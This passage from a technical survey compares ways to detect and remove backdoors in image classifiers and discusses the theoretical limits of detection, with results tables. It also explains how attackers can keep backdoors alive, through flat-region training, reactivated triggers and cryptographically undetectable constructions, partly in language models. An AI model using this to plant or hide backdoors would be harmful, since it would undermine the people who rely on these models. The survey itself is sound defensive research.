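$$\max_x \left[ f_t(x) - \max_{k \neq t} f_k(x) - \lambda\, C_t(x) \right]$$

$C_t(x)$ is the average similarity between the input's features and the genuine features of class $t$, with negative similarities counted as zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

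The table averages Yang and colleagues' detection rates over the attacks in each group. A detection counts only if the method also names the correct target, and CSO used 10 clean images per class:

| Dataset | Source classes | Attacks | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Any | 8 | 72% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | One | 11 | 27% | 70% |
| GTSRB | Any | 8 | 64% | 83% |
| GTSRB | Seven | 8 | 46% | 79% |
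| TinyImageNet (40 classes) | Any | 7 | 69% | 82% |
| TinyImageNet (40 classes) | Seven | 8 | 45% | 75% |

CSO also reduced false alarms, so these gains didn't come just from flagging more models. Clean samples help most with source-specific backdoors. On CIFAR-10, for example, the detection rate for a single-pixel trigger with one source class and some correctly labelled triggered images was 20% without clean samples and 94% with them. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, remained hard to detect, but its detection rate rose from 16% to 56%.

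With one clean image per class, detection of the one-source patch attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 66% to 84%, but the false positive rate also rose, from 14% to 30%. With five per class, detection was 96% and the false positive rate was 8%, almost as good as with ten. Blurring the images made no difference to detection of this attack, and mislabelling 30% of them reduced it only from 96% to 90%.

Yang and colleagues used very low poisoning rates, so a lack of clean data probably reduces detection less in easier cases than it did here. With 10% poisoning, CSO raised detection of Bpp, an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image, from 66% to 88%. For WaNet, which warps images, MM-BD's detection rate was already 98%, and CSO lowered it to 96%.

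### Requirements compared

The times for Neural Cleanse, MM-BD, FreeEagle, HTell and DFBScanner are per GTSRB model and come from tests by Yu and colleagues on similar hardware. DFBScanner ran without a graphics processor.

| Detector | What it probes | Data and reference models | Access to weights | Assumption about target labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBBA | Label energies on unaltered images | Images from any task | None; output scores are enough | Few targets | One pass per image |
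| Neural Cleanse | Smallest patch that produces each label | Clean task samples | All, for the search | Few targets | About 70 minutes |
| MM-BD | Largest margin for each label | None | All, for the search | Few targets | About 65 seconds |
| MM-BD with CSO | Largest margin without the class's genuine features | A few clean images per class | All, for the search | Few targets | Slightly more than MM-BD |
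| FreeEagle | Response of the later layers to artificial features | Clean and backdoored models to set the threshold | Later layers | Few targets, though any source classes | About 4.6 minutes |
| HTell | Response of the last layers to random vectors | Clean and backdoored models for calibration | Only the ability to run the early and last layers separately | One target; a variant allows every class to be one | 13 milliseconds |
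| DFBScanner | Final-layer weights and biases | Clean and backdoored models for calibration, or a mostly clean collection | Final layer | None for detection; one target if it is to name the label | 1 millisecond |
| TRODO | How easily unrelated images can be made to look familiar | Images from outside the task | All, for the search | None | Several passes per image, with no search for each class |
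| CLIP-Inspector | Faint pattern that produces each label on unrelated images | About 1,000 images from outside the task | All, for the search | Few targets, all on the list of candidates | Under an hour for 50 classes |

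## Removal by fine-tuning, pruning or added modules

An owner may still need to use a model that fails a detector's test. Output correction must check inputs for as long as the model runs, while removing the backdoor from the weights aims to repair the model once. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which here means training the model a little longer on clean, correctly labelled images.

### Why fine-tuning on clean images often fails

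Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, explain the problem with two losses. The clean loss, $L_{\text{clean}}$, is low when the model gives clean images their correct labels. The backdoor loss, $L_{\text{bd}}$, is low when it gives triggered images the attacker's label. An ideal repair would lower the first and raise the second:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) - L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)$$

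Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute the backdoor loss, so ordinary fine-tuning only reduces the clean loss. The backdoored traffic-sign model already classifies clean stop signs well, and no fine-tuning image has a sticker, so nothing directly penalises the model for linking the sticker to "speed limit 80".

To see what happens to the backdoor, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models with four different backdoors. They used all the clean images they had, so a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure. They then measured both losses along a straight line from the backdoored weights through the fine-tuned ones:

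$$\theta_t = \theta_{\text{init}} + t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}})$$

The backdoored model is at $t = 0$ and the fine-tuned one at $t = 1$. Between them, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets, which uses a simple patch. Just beyond $t = 1$, the backdoor loss rose sharply and attack success dropped, with little increase in the clean loss. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

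A standard approximation suggests why. If the backdoored weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, its slope there is zero, and the loss at first rises with the square of the distance:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t) - L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_{\text{init}}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

Here $d$ is the step from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned ones, and $H$ describes how sharply the backdoor loss curves. If the loss has risen by 0.05 at $t = 1$, it should have risen by about 0.2 at $t = 2$. The approximation is reliable only near the starting weights, and it predicts almost no rise if the loss is flat in the direction of $d$.

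An attacker can exploit this by training the backdoor into a flat region. Wei and colleagues did so for the patch attack on CIFAR-10 at three increasing levels of flatness. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack still worked 26.3%, 33.0% and 71.2% of the time.

### Fine-Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network, usually by setting their weights to zero. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, credit Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method, as the first effective defence to combine pruning with fine-tuning. Fine-Pruning runs clean images through the model, removes neurons that respond weakly to them, and then fine-tunes what is left. A neuron that responds only to the sticker would be inactive on clean signs, so pruning should remove it. Fine-tuning is meant to recover lost accuracy and weaken any part of the backdoor that shares neurons with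 normal features.

Pruning can't isolate the backdoor when the same neurons respond to both clean images and the trigger. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Fine-Pruning left an average attack success rate of 52.3% over seven attacks, worse than the 38.9% left by fine-tuning alone. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning left a success rate of 57.1% in Wei and colleagues' tests but 4.0% in *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*. Both papers used a 10% poisoning rate, but their networks differed slightly and they used different amounts of clean data.

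### Moving further from the original weights

Distance-Driven Detoxification, or D3, follows directly from the loss analysis. It moves some of the weights as far as possible from their original values while keeping the clean loss acceptable:

$$\min_{\theta} \; -\lVert \theta_s - \theta_{\text{init},s} \rVert + \lambda \max(0,\, L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) - \epsilon)$$

The subscript $s$ means that the distance covers only the weights of the network's linear layers, which reduces the risk of overfitting to a small clean set. D3 also keeps the overall size of these weights fixed, because doubling every weight in the last layer would increase the distance without changing the predicted label.

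Wei and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the penalty starts when the typical probability of the correct label falls below about 90%. Raising the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, from 10 to 40 increased average clean accuracy over three attacks from 92.1% to 92.5%, but also raised attack success for the blended picture from 0.2% to 23.4%.

This table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. Each defence had clean images equal to 5% of the training set:

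| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 95.0% | 1.5% | 57.1% | 0.7% |
| Blended picture | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| WaNet warp | 89.7% | 17.1% | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.3% | 78.4% | 99.0% | 1.3% |
| Trigger computed for each image | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.04% | 0.06% |

Average clean accuracy over these attacks was 92.0% before any defence and 92.3% after D3. Measuring the distance adds little overhead to ordinary fine-tuning. D3 was also effective against the patch attack trained into a flat region, reducing attack success to 1.2% in the hardest case.

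D3 can use artificial clean images instead of real ones. With 2,500 artificial images resembling CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success to 1.1% or less on the three attacks tested. But a diffusion model generated these images, and training such a model requires pictures similar to the task's.

### Enlarging the target's logit margin

Logit Margin Repulsion (LMR) needs fewer clean images than D3, but it first has to identify the target label. To do this, it trains the model to misclassify clean images until accuracy is close to chance, which suppresses the normal features but should leave the backdoor mostly intact. LMR then averages each label's log probability over a batch of clean images and takes the label with the highest average as the suspected target. As explained earlier, these averages rank the labels in the same order as mean label energies, so this step resembles EBBA's test. Unlike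 EBBA, LMR uses clean task images and damages the model first to make the bias toward the target label clearer. The paper reports that this step always found the right label.

The repair then reduces the logit of the suspected target $c$ on clean images of other classes. If $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$, the main penalty on an image is

$$\max\left(0,\; z_c - \max_{j \ne c} z_j + m_1\right)$$

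When $m_1 = 3$, the clean stop sign with logits of 5 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit 80" has no penalty, because its margin is 3. If the logit for "stop" were 4, the penalty would be 1. LMR also adds an ordinary classification loss that leaves out images of the suspected target class, and a smaller penalty that keeps each correct label's score above that of the highest-scoring wrong label.

A margin of 3 wouldn't stop the sticker in the running example, which adds 7 to the "speed limit 80" logit. In a CIFAR-10 test with only the classification loss and the main penalty, attack success fell from 69.6% to 4.8% as the researchers raised $m_1$ from 1 to 10. Adding the smaller penalty reduced it to 0.7%. The main experiments worked well with a margin of only 3, so the repair probably also weakens the trigger's effect on the logits.

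The second stage finds the final-layer features whose weights for the suspected target changed most during the first stage. It disconnects these features from every label, then fine-tunes the model to restore accuracy on genuine images of the target class. The pruning makes it harder for the backdoor to return during fine-tuning.

The main experiments used clean data equal to 1% of the dataset. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, LMR used only 10 images (0.02% of the training set) and reduced attack success to about 0.5% for both a visible patch and an invisible trigger. Using more images mainly improved accuracy on clean inputs.

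LMR also works on conditional backdoors when the defender applies it before the operation that activates them. For a backdoor activated by storing the weights at lower precision, LMR reduced attack success after that step from 99.7% to 0.5%. LMR suppresses only one label, so a full-target attack could defeat it, but the experiments didn't include one.

### A path through a shuffled copy

Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), presented by Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, doesn't require the target label. It uses the fact that swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the model's output.

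In a tiny network, neuron A might detect the shape of a stop sign and raise the score for "stop", while neuron B detects the sticker and raises the score for "speed limit 80". Swapping the two neurons gives a copy that behaves identically. But averaging the weights of the original and the copy gives two identical neurons, each of which responds partly to the shape and partly to the sticker and raises both scores equally, so the averaged network has lost both of the original responses. Training on clean images can restore the response to the shape, but it does not reward restoring the response to the sticker.

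TSC shuffles a copy so that its neurons match the original's as poorly as possible. It then joins the two models with a curve through the space of possible weights:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_{AB} + t^2\,\theta_B$$

The defender keeps the end points $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ fixed and trains the middle point $\theta_{AB}$ on clean images so that models along the whole curve classify them well. TSC takes the model at $t = 0.4$, a weighted average of the original (36%), the trained middle point (48%) and the shuffled copy (16%). This model has a weaker backdoor but also lower clean accuracy. In a second stage, TSC reorders this model's neurons to match the original's, trains another curve between the two, and again takes the model at $t = 0.4$. For ordinary classifiers, Peng and colleagues repeat both stages three times.

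TSC's shuffle provably raises an upper bound on the loss along the first curve. A higher bound allows a higher loss but doesn't guarantee that the backdoor loss increases. The evidence for TSC is therefore mainly experimental.

Each of the six curves takes 200 passes through the clean set. If the clean set is 5% of the training set, the 1,200 passes process as many images as 60 passes through the full training set, which may be a large part of the computation needed to train a new model. TSC still makes sense for a defender who has the computing time but too few images to train from scratch.

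It can also repair encoders trained without labels. Peng and colleagues used about 120,000 captioned photographs to repair a backdoored version of CLIP, cutting attack success on three downstream tasks from at least 97.9% to at most 1.5%.

### Steering features away from the target class

Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense, or PGBD, works on the model's internal features. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, give each class $c$ a prototype $P_c$, which is roughly the average of its clean images' features at one layer. The direction from that class to the target class $t$ is then $V_c = P_t - P_c$. A trigger tends to push an image's features in this direction, so PGBD penalises clean images whose features lean the same way:

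$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \cos(\nabla L_p,\, V_c), \qquad L_p = \lVert f(x) - P_c \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The gradient $\nabla L_p$ points from the class's prototype towards the image's features. Suppose there are only two features, with the "stop" prototype at (1, 0) and the "speed limit 80" prototype at (4, 4), so $V_c$ is (3, 4). A stop sign with features (2, 1) is displaced from its prototype by (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.99 with $V_c$. A displacement of (4, −3) is at a right angle to $V_c$, so its cosine is 0.

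The basic version uses Neural Cleanse to find the target label. Another version treats each class as the target in turn, and it reduced attack success from 85.1% to 1.0% on an all-to-all backdoor. This second version takes longer with more classes, needing about 30 passes through the clean data on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100.

Amula and colleagues also tested triggers that are ordinary objects in the scene. In a face classifier with sunglasses as the trigger, PGBD reduced attack success from 86.2% to 5.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 71.7%. Such triggers are difficult for input purification too.

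The next table compares the four recent methods. The figures are averages over the attacks in each paper's main results, except that D3's cover only the five in the earlier table and LMR's leave out conditional backdoors. Poisoning rates were 10% for D3 and LMR, 0.5% to 5% for TSC, and 1% for PGBD, so small differences between methods mean little:

| Method and dataset | Clean data | Training | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
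|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3, CIFAR-10 | 5% | Slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning | 92.0%, 92.3% | 96.4%, 0.5% |
| LMR, CIFAR-10 | 1% | About 20 passes in the paper's example; no time given | 95.6%, 95.0% | 96.8%, 0.5% |
| LMR, ImageNet | 1% | No time given | 82.5%, 82.3% | 94.2%, 0.7% |
| TSC, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 1,200 passes | 93.2%, 90.5% | 88.5%, 5.5% |
| TSC, ImageNet100 | 5% | 1,200 passes | 82.9%, 78.7% | 81.2%, 4.2% |
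| PGBD, CIFAR-10 | About 5% | 35 passes, or 20 to 26 minutes | 92.0%, 87.6% | 93.3%, 3.0% |
| PGBD, TinyImageNet | About 5% | 35 passes | 57.0%, 43.9% | 96.4%, 17.8% |

Some results were much worse than the averages. TSC did worst on the blended picture, where up to 12.6% of attacks still worked. On TinyImageNet, PGBD reduced the model's original accuracy by almost a quarter, and more than one in six attacks still worked.

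### Weight removal without data

Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) changes a network's weights without clean images, using only the weights themselves. A convolutional layer has many channels, each detecting one kind of pattern. A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the small change in the image that causes it. Zheng and colleagues argue that channels that detect a trigger should have unusually large constants, because a small trigger has to cause a large change.

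Computing the exact constant is difficult, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, this is

$$\lVert \mathbf{w}_k^{(l)} \rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

The first factor measures the strength of the channel's own weights, and the product measures how much the earlier layers can amplify a change. That product is the same for every channel in the layer, so CLP compares only the first factors. It removes any channel whose first factor is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean. If the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.2 and $u$ is 3, CLP removes every channel above 1.6.

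Some sensitive channels also help classify clean inputs, so pruning them can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Clean and Compact*, Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran CLP on backdoored CIFAR-100 models. Average attack success fell from 79.3% to 2.3%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 70.1% to 51.4%.

Phan and colleagues' own method, C&C, weakens suspicious parts of a layer without removing whole channels. It splits each layer's weights into components, each with a strength called its singular value. Triggered images tend to produce much stronger activations than clean ones, and they found that the components with the largest singular values contribute most to this difference. C&C scales down the components with unusually large singular values.

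C&C then recovers lost accuracy with artificial images. Many networks have batch normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of each layer's values from training. C&C creates 5,120 images that reproduce these statistics and uses them to train the repaired model to give the same outputs as the original. Because copying the original could bring the backdoor back, C&C also makes small adversarial changes to the artificial images and trains the repaired model to disagree with the original on them. The original model assigns many of these altered images to the target class, so they can stand in for triggered images.

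The training takes five passes and updates only the batch normalisation layers. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, training alone left attack success at 96.7%. Scaling alone reduced it to 14.3%, and both steps together reduced it to 4.5%, so most of the removal came from scaling.

The next table gives averages for both data-free methods, with 10% poisoning. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by attack success:

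| Models | No defence | CLP | C&C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one target label | 93.7% / 99.4% | 89.3% / 2.4% | 91.8% / 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 93.8% / 91.9% | 89.3% / 1.7% | 92.5% / 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 98.4% / 97.1% | 97.8% / 8.1% | 97.9% / 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% / 79.3% | 51.4% / 2.3% | 67.1% / 3.6% |

Neither method compares labels, which may help explain why both still work when every class is a target. A defence can change the weights without clean task samples, as CLP and C&C do, whereas EBBA+ leaves the weights alone. A defender who has the weights but no data can therefore choose between changing the weights and correcting the outputs.

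### Training modules around a fixed model

REFINE, from Chen, Shao and colleagues, leaves the model's weights unchanged but does require training. It places one module before the model to transform the image and another after it to reassign the labels. For example, the model's output for "speed limit 80" might now mean "stop". The first module then has to turn a stop sign into an image that the model classifies as "speed limit 80", which the second module converts back to "stop".

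Reassigning the labels pushes the input module to change the image substantially. If every label kept its meaning, the module could achieve high accuracy on clean images while barely altering them, and the sticker would survive. With new meanings, the module has to build new features, and the sticker is unlikely to survive in a form that triggers the backdoor.

To train REFINE's input module, the defender needs clean task images and the model's weights, because training calculates how changes to the image affect the model's output. After training, every image goes through the module and then once through the model. REFINE doesn't flag suspicious images, so it needs no detection threshold. However, it also transforms every clean image, so any flaw in the module affects all of them.

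REFINE, like EBBA+, leaves the original backdoor in place for anyone who runs the model without the added modules. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged, but only EBBA+ also avoids training anything new, so "without model retraining" describes a different benefit for each.

### Backdoors that survive removal

Changing the weights may not remove the backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found that the original backdoor can remain dormant in a defended model even when the attack success rate is low. An attacker may be able to reactivate it with a modified trigger, without changing the repaired weights.

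Attack success rates are usually measured only with the original trigger. Suppose that after a repair, the "stop" logit exceeds the "speed limit 80" logit by 8 on a clean stop sign, and the original sticker still adds 7 to the "speed limit 80" logit. The attack fails, and the measured success rate could be 0%. A modified sticker that adds 9 would work, but retesting with the original sticker would not reveal this.

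Every copy of a model repaired by weight removal includes the repair, and an engineer can't switch it off by accident. But the link between trigger and target label may survive in a weaker form. LMR's pruning step guards against the backdoor returning during later fine-tuning, which is a different risk from an attacker changing the trigger.

Removal may still make an attack harder. If someone runs an EBBA+ model without its check, the original sticker works immediately. If the owner repairs the weights instead, the attacker may have to design a new trigger, and a sticker already on a street sign may stop working. A cautious owner could also check the repaired model's inputs, but this would require the ongoing computation of output correction as well as the repair.

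### Removal and output correction compared

| | Removal with clean data | Removal without data | REFINE | Output correction with EBBA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | From 10 images to 5% of the training set in the tests above | None | Clean task images | No training images, though setting a threshold may need some |
| One-off cost | From a few passes through a small set to a large share of full training | Calculations on the weights; C&C adds five passes through artificial images | Training the input module | Little or none |
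| Cost per input | None | None; C&C can make the model faster | One pass through the added module | At least one extra pass for each image checked |
| Weight access | Read and change | Read and change | Read, to train the module | None; output scores are enough |
| Clean accuracy | From almost no loss to more than 20 points | Losses of about 1 to 19 points on average | Depends on how well the module handles clean images | Errors on clean images that it wrongly flags |
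| What remains in the model | Possibly a dormant backdoor | Possibly a dormant backdoor | The original backdoor | The original backdoor |

Output correction is the only one of these options that customers of a hosted service can apply themselves, because the others require access to the weights. For someone with the weights and a few dozen clean images, weight removal looks like the better choice based on LMR's results, particularly when there is only one target label. Output correction is more attractive when the owner has to keep the exact model, for example because a regulator has approved it.

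### When a one-off repair becomes cheaper

Suppose a repair takes one hour of fine-tuning, two to three times as long as PGBD took, and the owner already has the clean images. Output correction has no set-up cost but runs extra passes through the model. If a second of computing costs the same in both cases, the repair becomes cheaper after

$$N = \frac{3{,}600}{k\,q\,t}$$

images, where $k$ is the number of corrupted copies per checked image, $q$ is the share of images checked, and $t$ is the time per pass in seconds. The first three rows below use the 12 milliseconds per pass from the earlier camera example. The last uses the 0.201 milliseconds that Phan and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18 on a fast graphics card:

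| Check | Extra time per image, on average | Break-even point | Time to reach it at 30 images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of every image | 12 ms | 300,000 images | 2.8 hours |
| Three copies of every image | 36 ms | 100,000 images | 56 minutes |
| One copy of 10% of images | 1.2 ms | 3 million images | 28 hours |
| One copy of every image, fast card | 0.201 ms | 17.9 million images | 6.9 days |

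A car's camera would pass all of these points within about a week of driving. A clinic that classifies 1,000 scans a day would need 300 days to reach the first and 49 years to reach the last, so it has little reason to prefer a repair on the basis of computing time.

C&C can make removal even more attractive, because it can compress the model while repairing it. Halving the number of parameters cut the time per image from 0.201 to 0.143 milliseconds, but clean accuracy for the patch attack fell from 94.1% to 92.2%.

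Collecting clean data can take longer than the fine-tuning. If the owner has to label 2,500 images at 10 seconds each, that adds almost 7 hours of work. If an hour of labelling counts the same as an hour of computing, the first break-even point rises from 300,000 images to about 2.4 million. Labelling the 10 images that LMR used in its smallest test would take less than two minutes.

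## General limits on detection and weaknesses in how defences are tested

Every detector described so far assumes something about backdoors, such as that the trigger is small or that the target label has unusually low energy. Theory shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. Experiments have to test whether a particular assumption holds, and most have covered a narrow range of attacks and models.

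### A planted trigger can look like a natural feature

Many defences treat poisoned training samples as outliers. Statisticians can find outliers reliably when they know something about the normal data, for example that it follows a bell curve, but nobody has a description like that for photographs. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without such a description, a trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

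In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left every label correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". Someone who collected photographs of cats in hats could have produced much the same dataset without tampering. Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to another picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer".

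The argument concerns finding poisoned samples in a training set, and only part of it applies to a finished model. The same images produce the same model whoever added the hats, so inspecting the weights cannot reveal whether an attacker was involved. But a buyer may only need to know whether a small addition to an image can force a particular label. It can in both versions of the cat model, so both are unsafe. A detector that flagged the version made without an attacker would give a useful warning, although a benchmark would count it as a false positive.

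Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a statistical test. They prove that no detector can work against every possible attacker, except when the data can take only very few values. A detector must therefore rely, explicitly or implicitly, on some knowledge of the attacker.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average output on images with a certain feature when $k$ training images have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

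$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

To estimate this, they trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. In eight tests, they removed the most suspicious 10% or 20% of images and trained again. Accuracy on triggered images had ranged from 10.7% to 75.6%, and it rose to between 83.1% and 85.1%.

Even a sensible assumption like this one can fail because an attack is too strong. In one test with 5% poisoning, each half of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero and the AUROC was only 0.61. Using 30% of the dataset for each classifier, instead of half, raised the AUROC to 0.99.

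### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. The supplier keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The paper describes two ways to hide such a backdoor.

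The first works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The supplier adds a small network that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. This network changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

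This result applies to EBBA, which uses only a model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues' formal definitions cover classifiers with two labels, but the same construction could leave all the logits of a classifier with more labels unchanged on ordinary images. The label energies would then match the original model's, whatever images the defender chose. However, the construction doesn't hide the signature checker from someone who examines the network's structure.

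The second method hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It covers a much simpler kind of model, a network with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and stay fixed, so that training adjusts only the last layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\mathbf{g}_i^\top x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The supplier trains honestly on the correct data but draws the random weights $\mathbf{g}_i$ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to $x$ shifts every $\mathbf{g}_i^\top x$ by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(2\pi(u + \tfrac{1}{2})) = -\cos(2\pi u)$, every term changes sign and so does the answer. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can solve. A version for networks with ReLU units, which are more common, relies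 on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in random data.

Image classifiers normally have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second kind of backdoor could survive such training.

### Why practical detectors can still work

These results rule out a detector that catches every attack, but a detector could still catch the attacks people commonly use. Pichler and colleagues point to existing detectors that succeed in specific scenarios.

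Cryptographic backdoors also need more than poisoned labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned samples. If training on 10,000 labelled examples teaches the model that rule, a defender with 10,000 such examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot feasibly use this method to plant a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples.

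Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the first rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85–93% accurate. For the second rule, neither did better than chance.

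The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or use the secret to optimise the poisoned images. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which the buyer of a finished model rarely has. It removes one theoretical obstacle to detection but doesn't show that EBBA, or any other test that uses no task data, will succeed.

A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, a similar idea to EBBA+. The method works if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise.

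### What a review of 183 papers found

Abad and colleagues collected the backdoor-defence papers published at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, then added STRIP and Fine-Pruning because many papers compare against them. For each defence, they recorded its assumptions, the attacks and datasets its developers used, and their reported results.

About 73% of the papers in the review used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Most tests used attacks with visible triggers and changed labels, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. Some defences needed clean training data, some needed poisoned samples and others needed extra models, so their results were not directly comparable. According to the review's introduction, papers almost never test defences against attackers who know the defence, but the review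 counts such tests in 58% of papers.

Reporting was also inconsistent. About 65% of papers from AI conferences reported an attack success rate, but only 48% reported clean accuracy. For papers from security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%. About 5% of all the papers reported running time.

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one transformer (ViT-B/16). The tests covered five attacks, four poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and unpoisoned models. The table shows average clean accuracy followed by attack success for four of the defences at 5% poisoning. Without an attack or a defence, clean accuracy averaged about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

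| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Retrains the model to imitate a cleaner copy | 61.8% / 20.5% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| Metasift | Selects clean training data | 12.2% / 47.5% | 71.1% / 0.5% |
| SCALE-UP | Flags inputs that keep their label when brightened | 61.2% / 78.0% | 19.0% / 87.1% |
| BadExpert | Flags inputs using a model of the backdoor itself | 82.2% / 87.9% | 76.9% / 69.0% |

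NAD was one of the better defences on CIFAR-100 but destroyed the ImageNet models, while Metasift did the reverse. Some defences also badly damaged models that had no backdoor. AIBD, the adversarial-perturbation method, left unpoisoned CIFAR-100 models with an average accuracy of 3.6%.

Across ten runs of the same patch attack, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. Results reported from a single run could therefore be due to chance.

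Abad and colleagues ran each defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that several would probably have performed better with other settings. The 183 papers include those on EBBA and FedTGE, but Abad and colleagues tested neither method among the 16 they ran.

### Detection after quantization

Developers often quantize a model's weights, which means storing them with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. With 8 bits, each weight becomes a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a fixed step. If the step is 0.01, a weight of 0.3456 becomes 0.35.

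Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five defences on backdoored ResNet-18 models before and after quantization. They trained one model on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, with a white square as the trigger and 10% poisoning:

| Precision | Correct detections | Attack success, CIFAR-10 / GTSRB | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 / GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2 of 10 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 96.0% |
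| 8-bit | 0 of 10 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 96.0% |
| 4-bit, simulated | 1 of 10 | 91.0% / 99.3% | 52.7% / 95.6% |

Pandey and Ye's main result is that all five defences they tested had a detection rate of 0% after 8-bit quantization. But only Neural Cleanse got worse, going from two detections to none. The other four, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, had already detected nothing at full precision. The first three of these look for poisoned or triggered images within a set, so their failure is not surprising, because the test supplied clean images. Fine-Pruning is a repair method that Pandey and Ye adapted into a detector. They report no false positive rates.

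Neural Cleanse may have failed partly for technical reasons. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the reconstructed trigger for the target label had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit model, the triggers for every class had a size of exactly 27.9. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding distorts the gradients that guide the search. The software may instead have passed back no useful gradient at all. The PyTorch function they used normally converts only fully connected layers, and a ResNet-18 has just one, at the end. If that layer blocks the gradient, only the penalty on size guides the search, which would give every class the same result.

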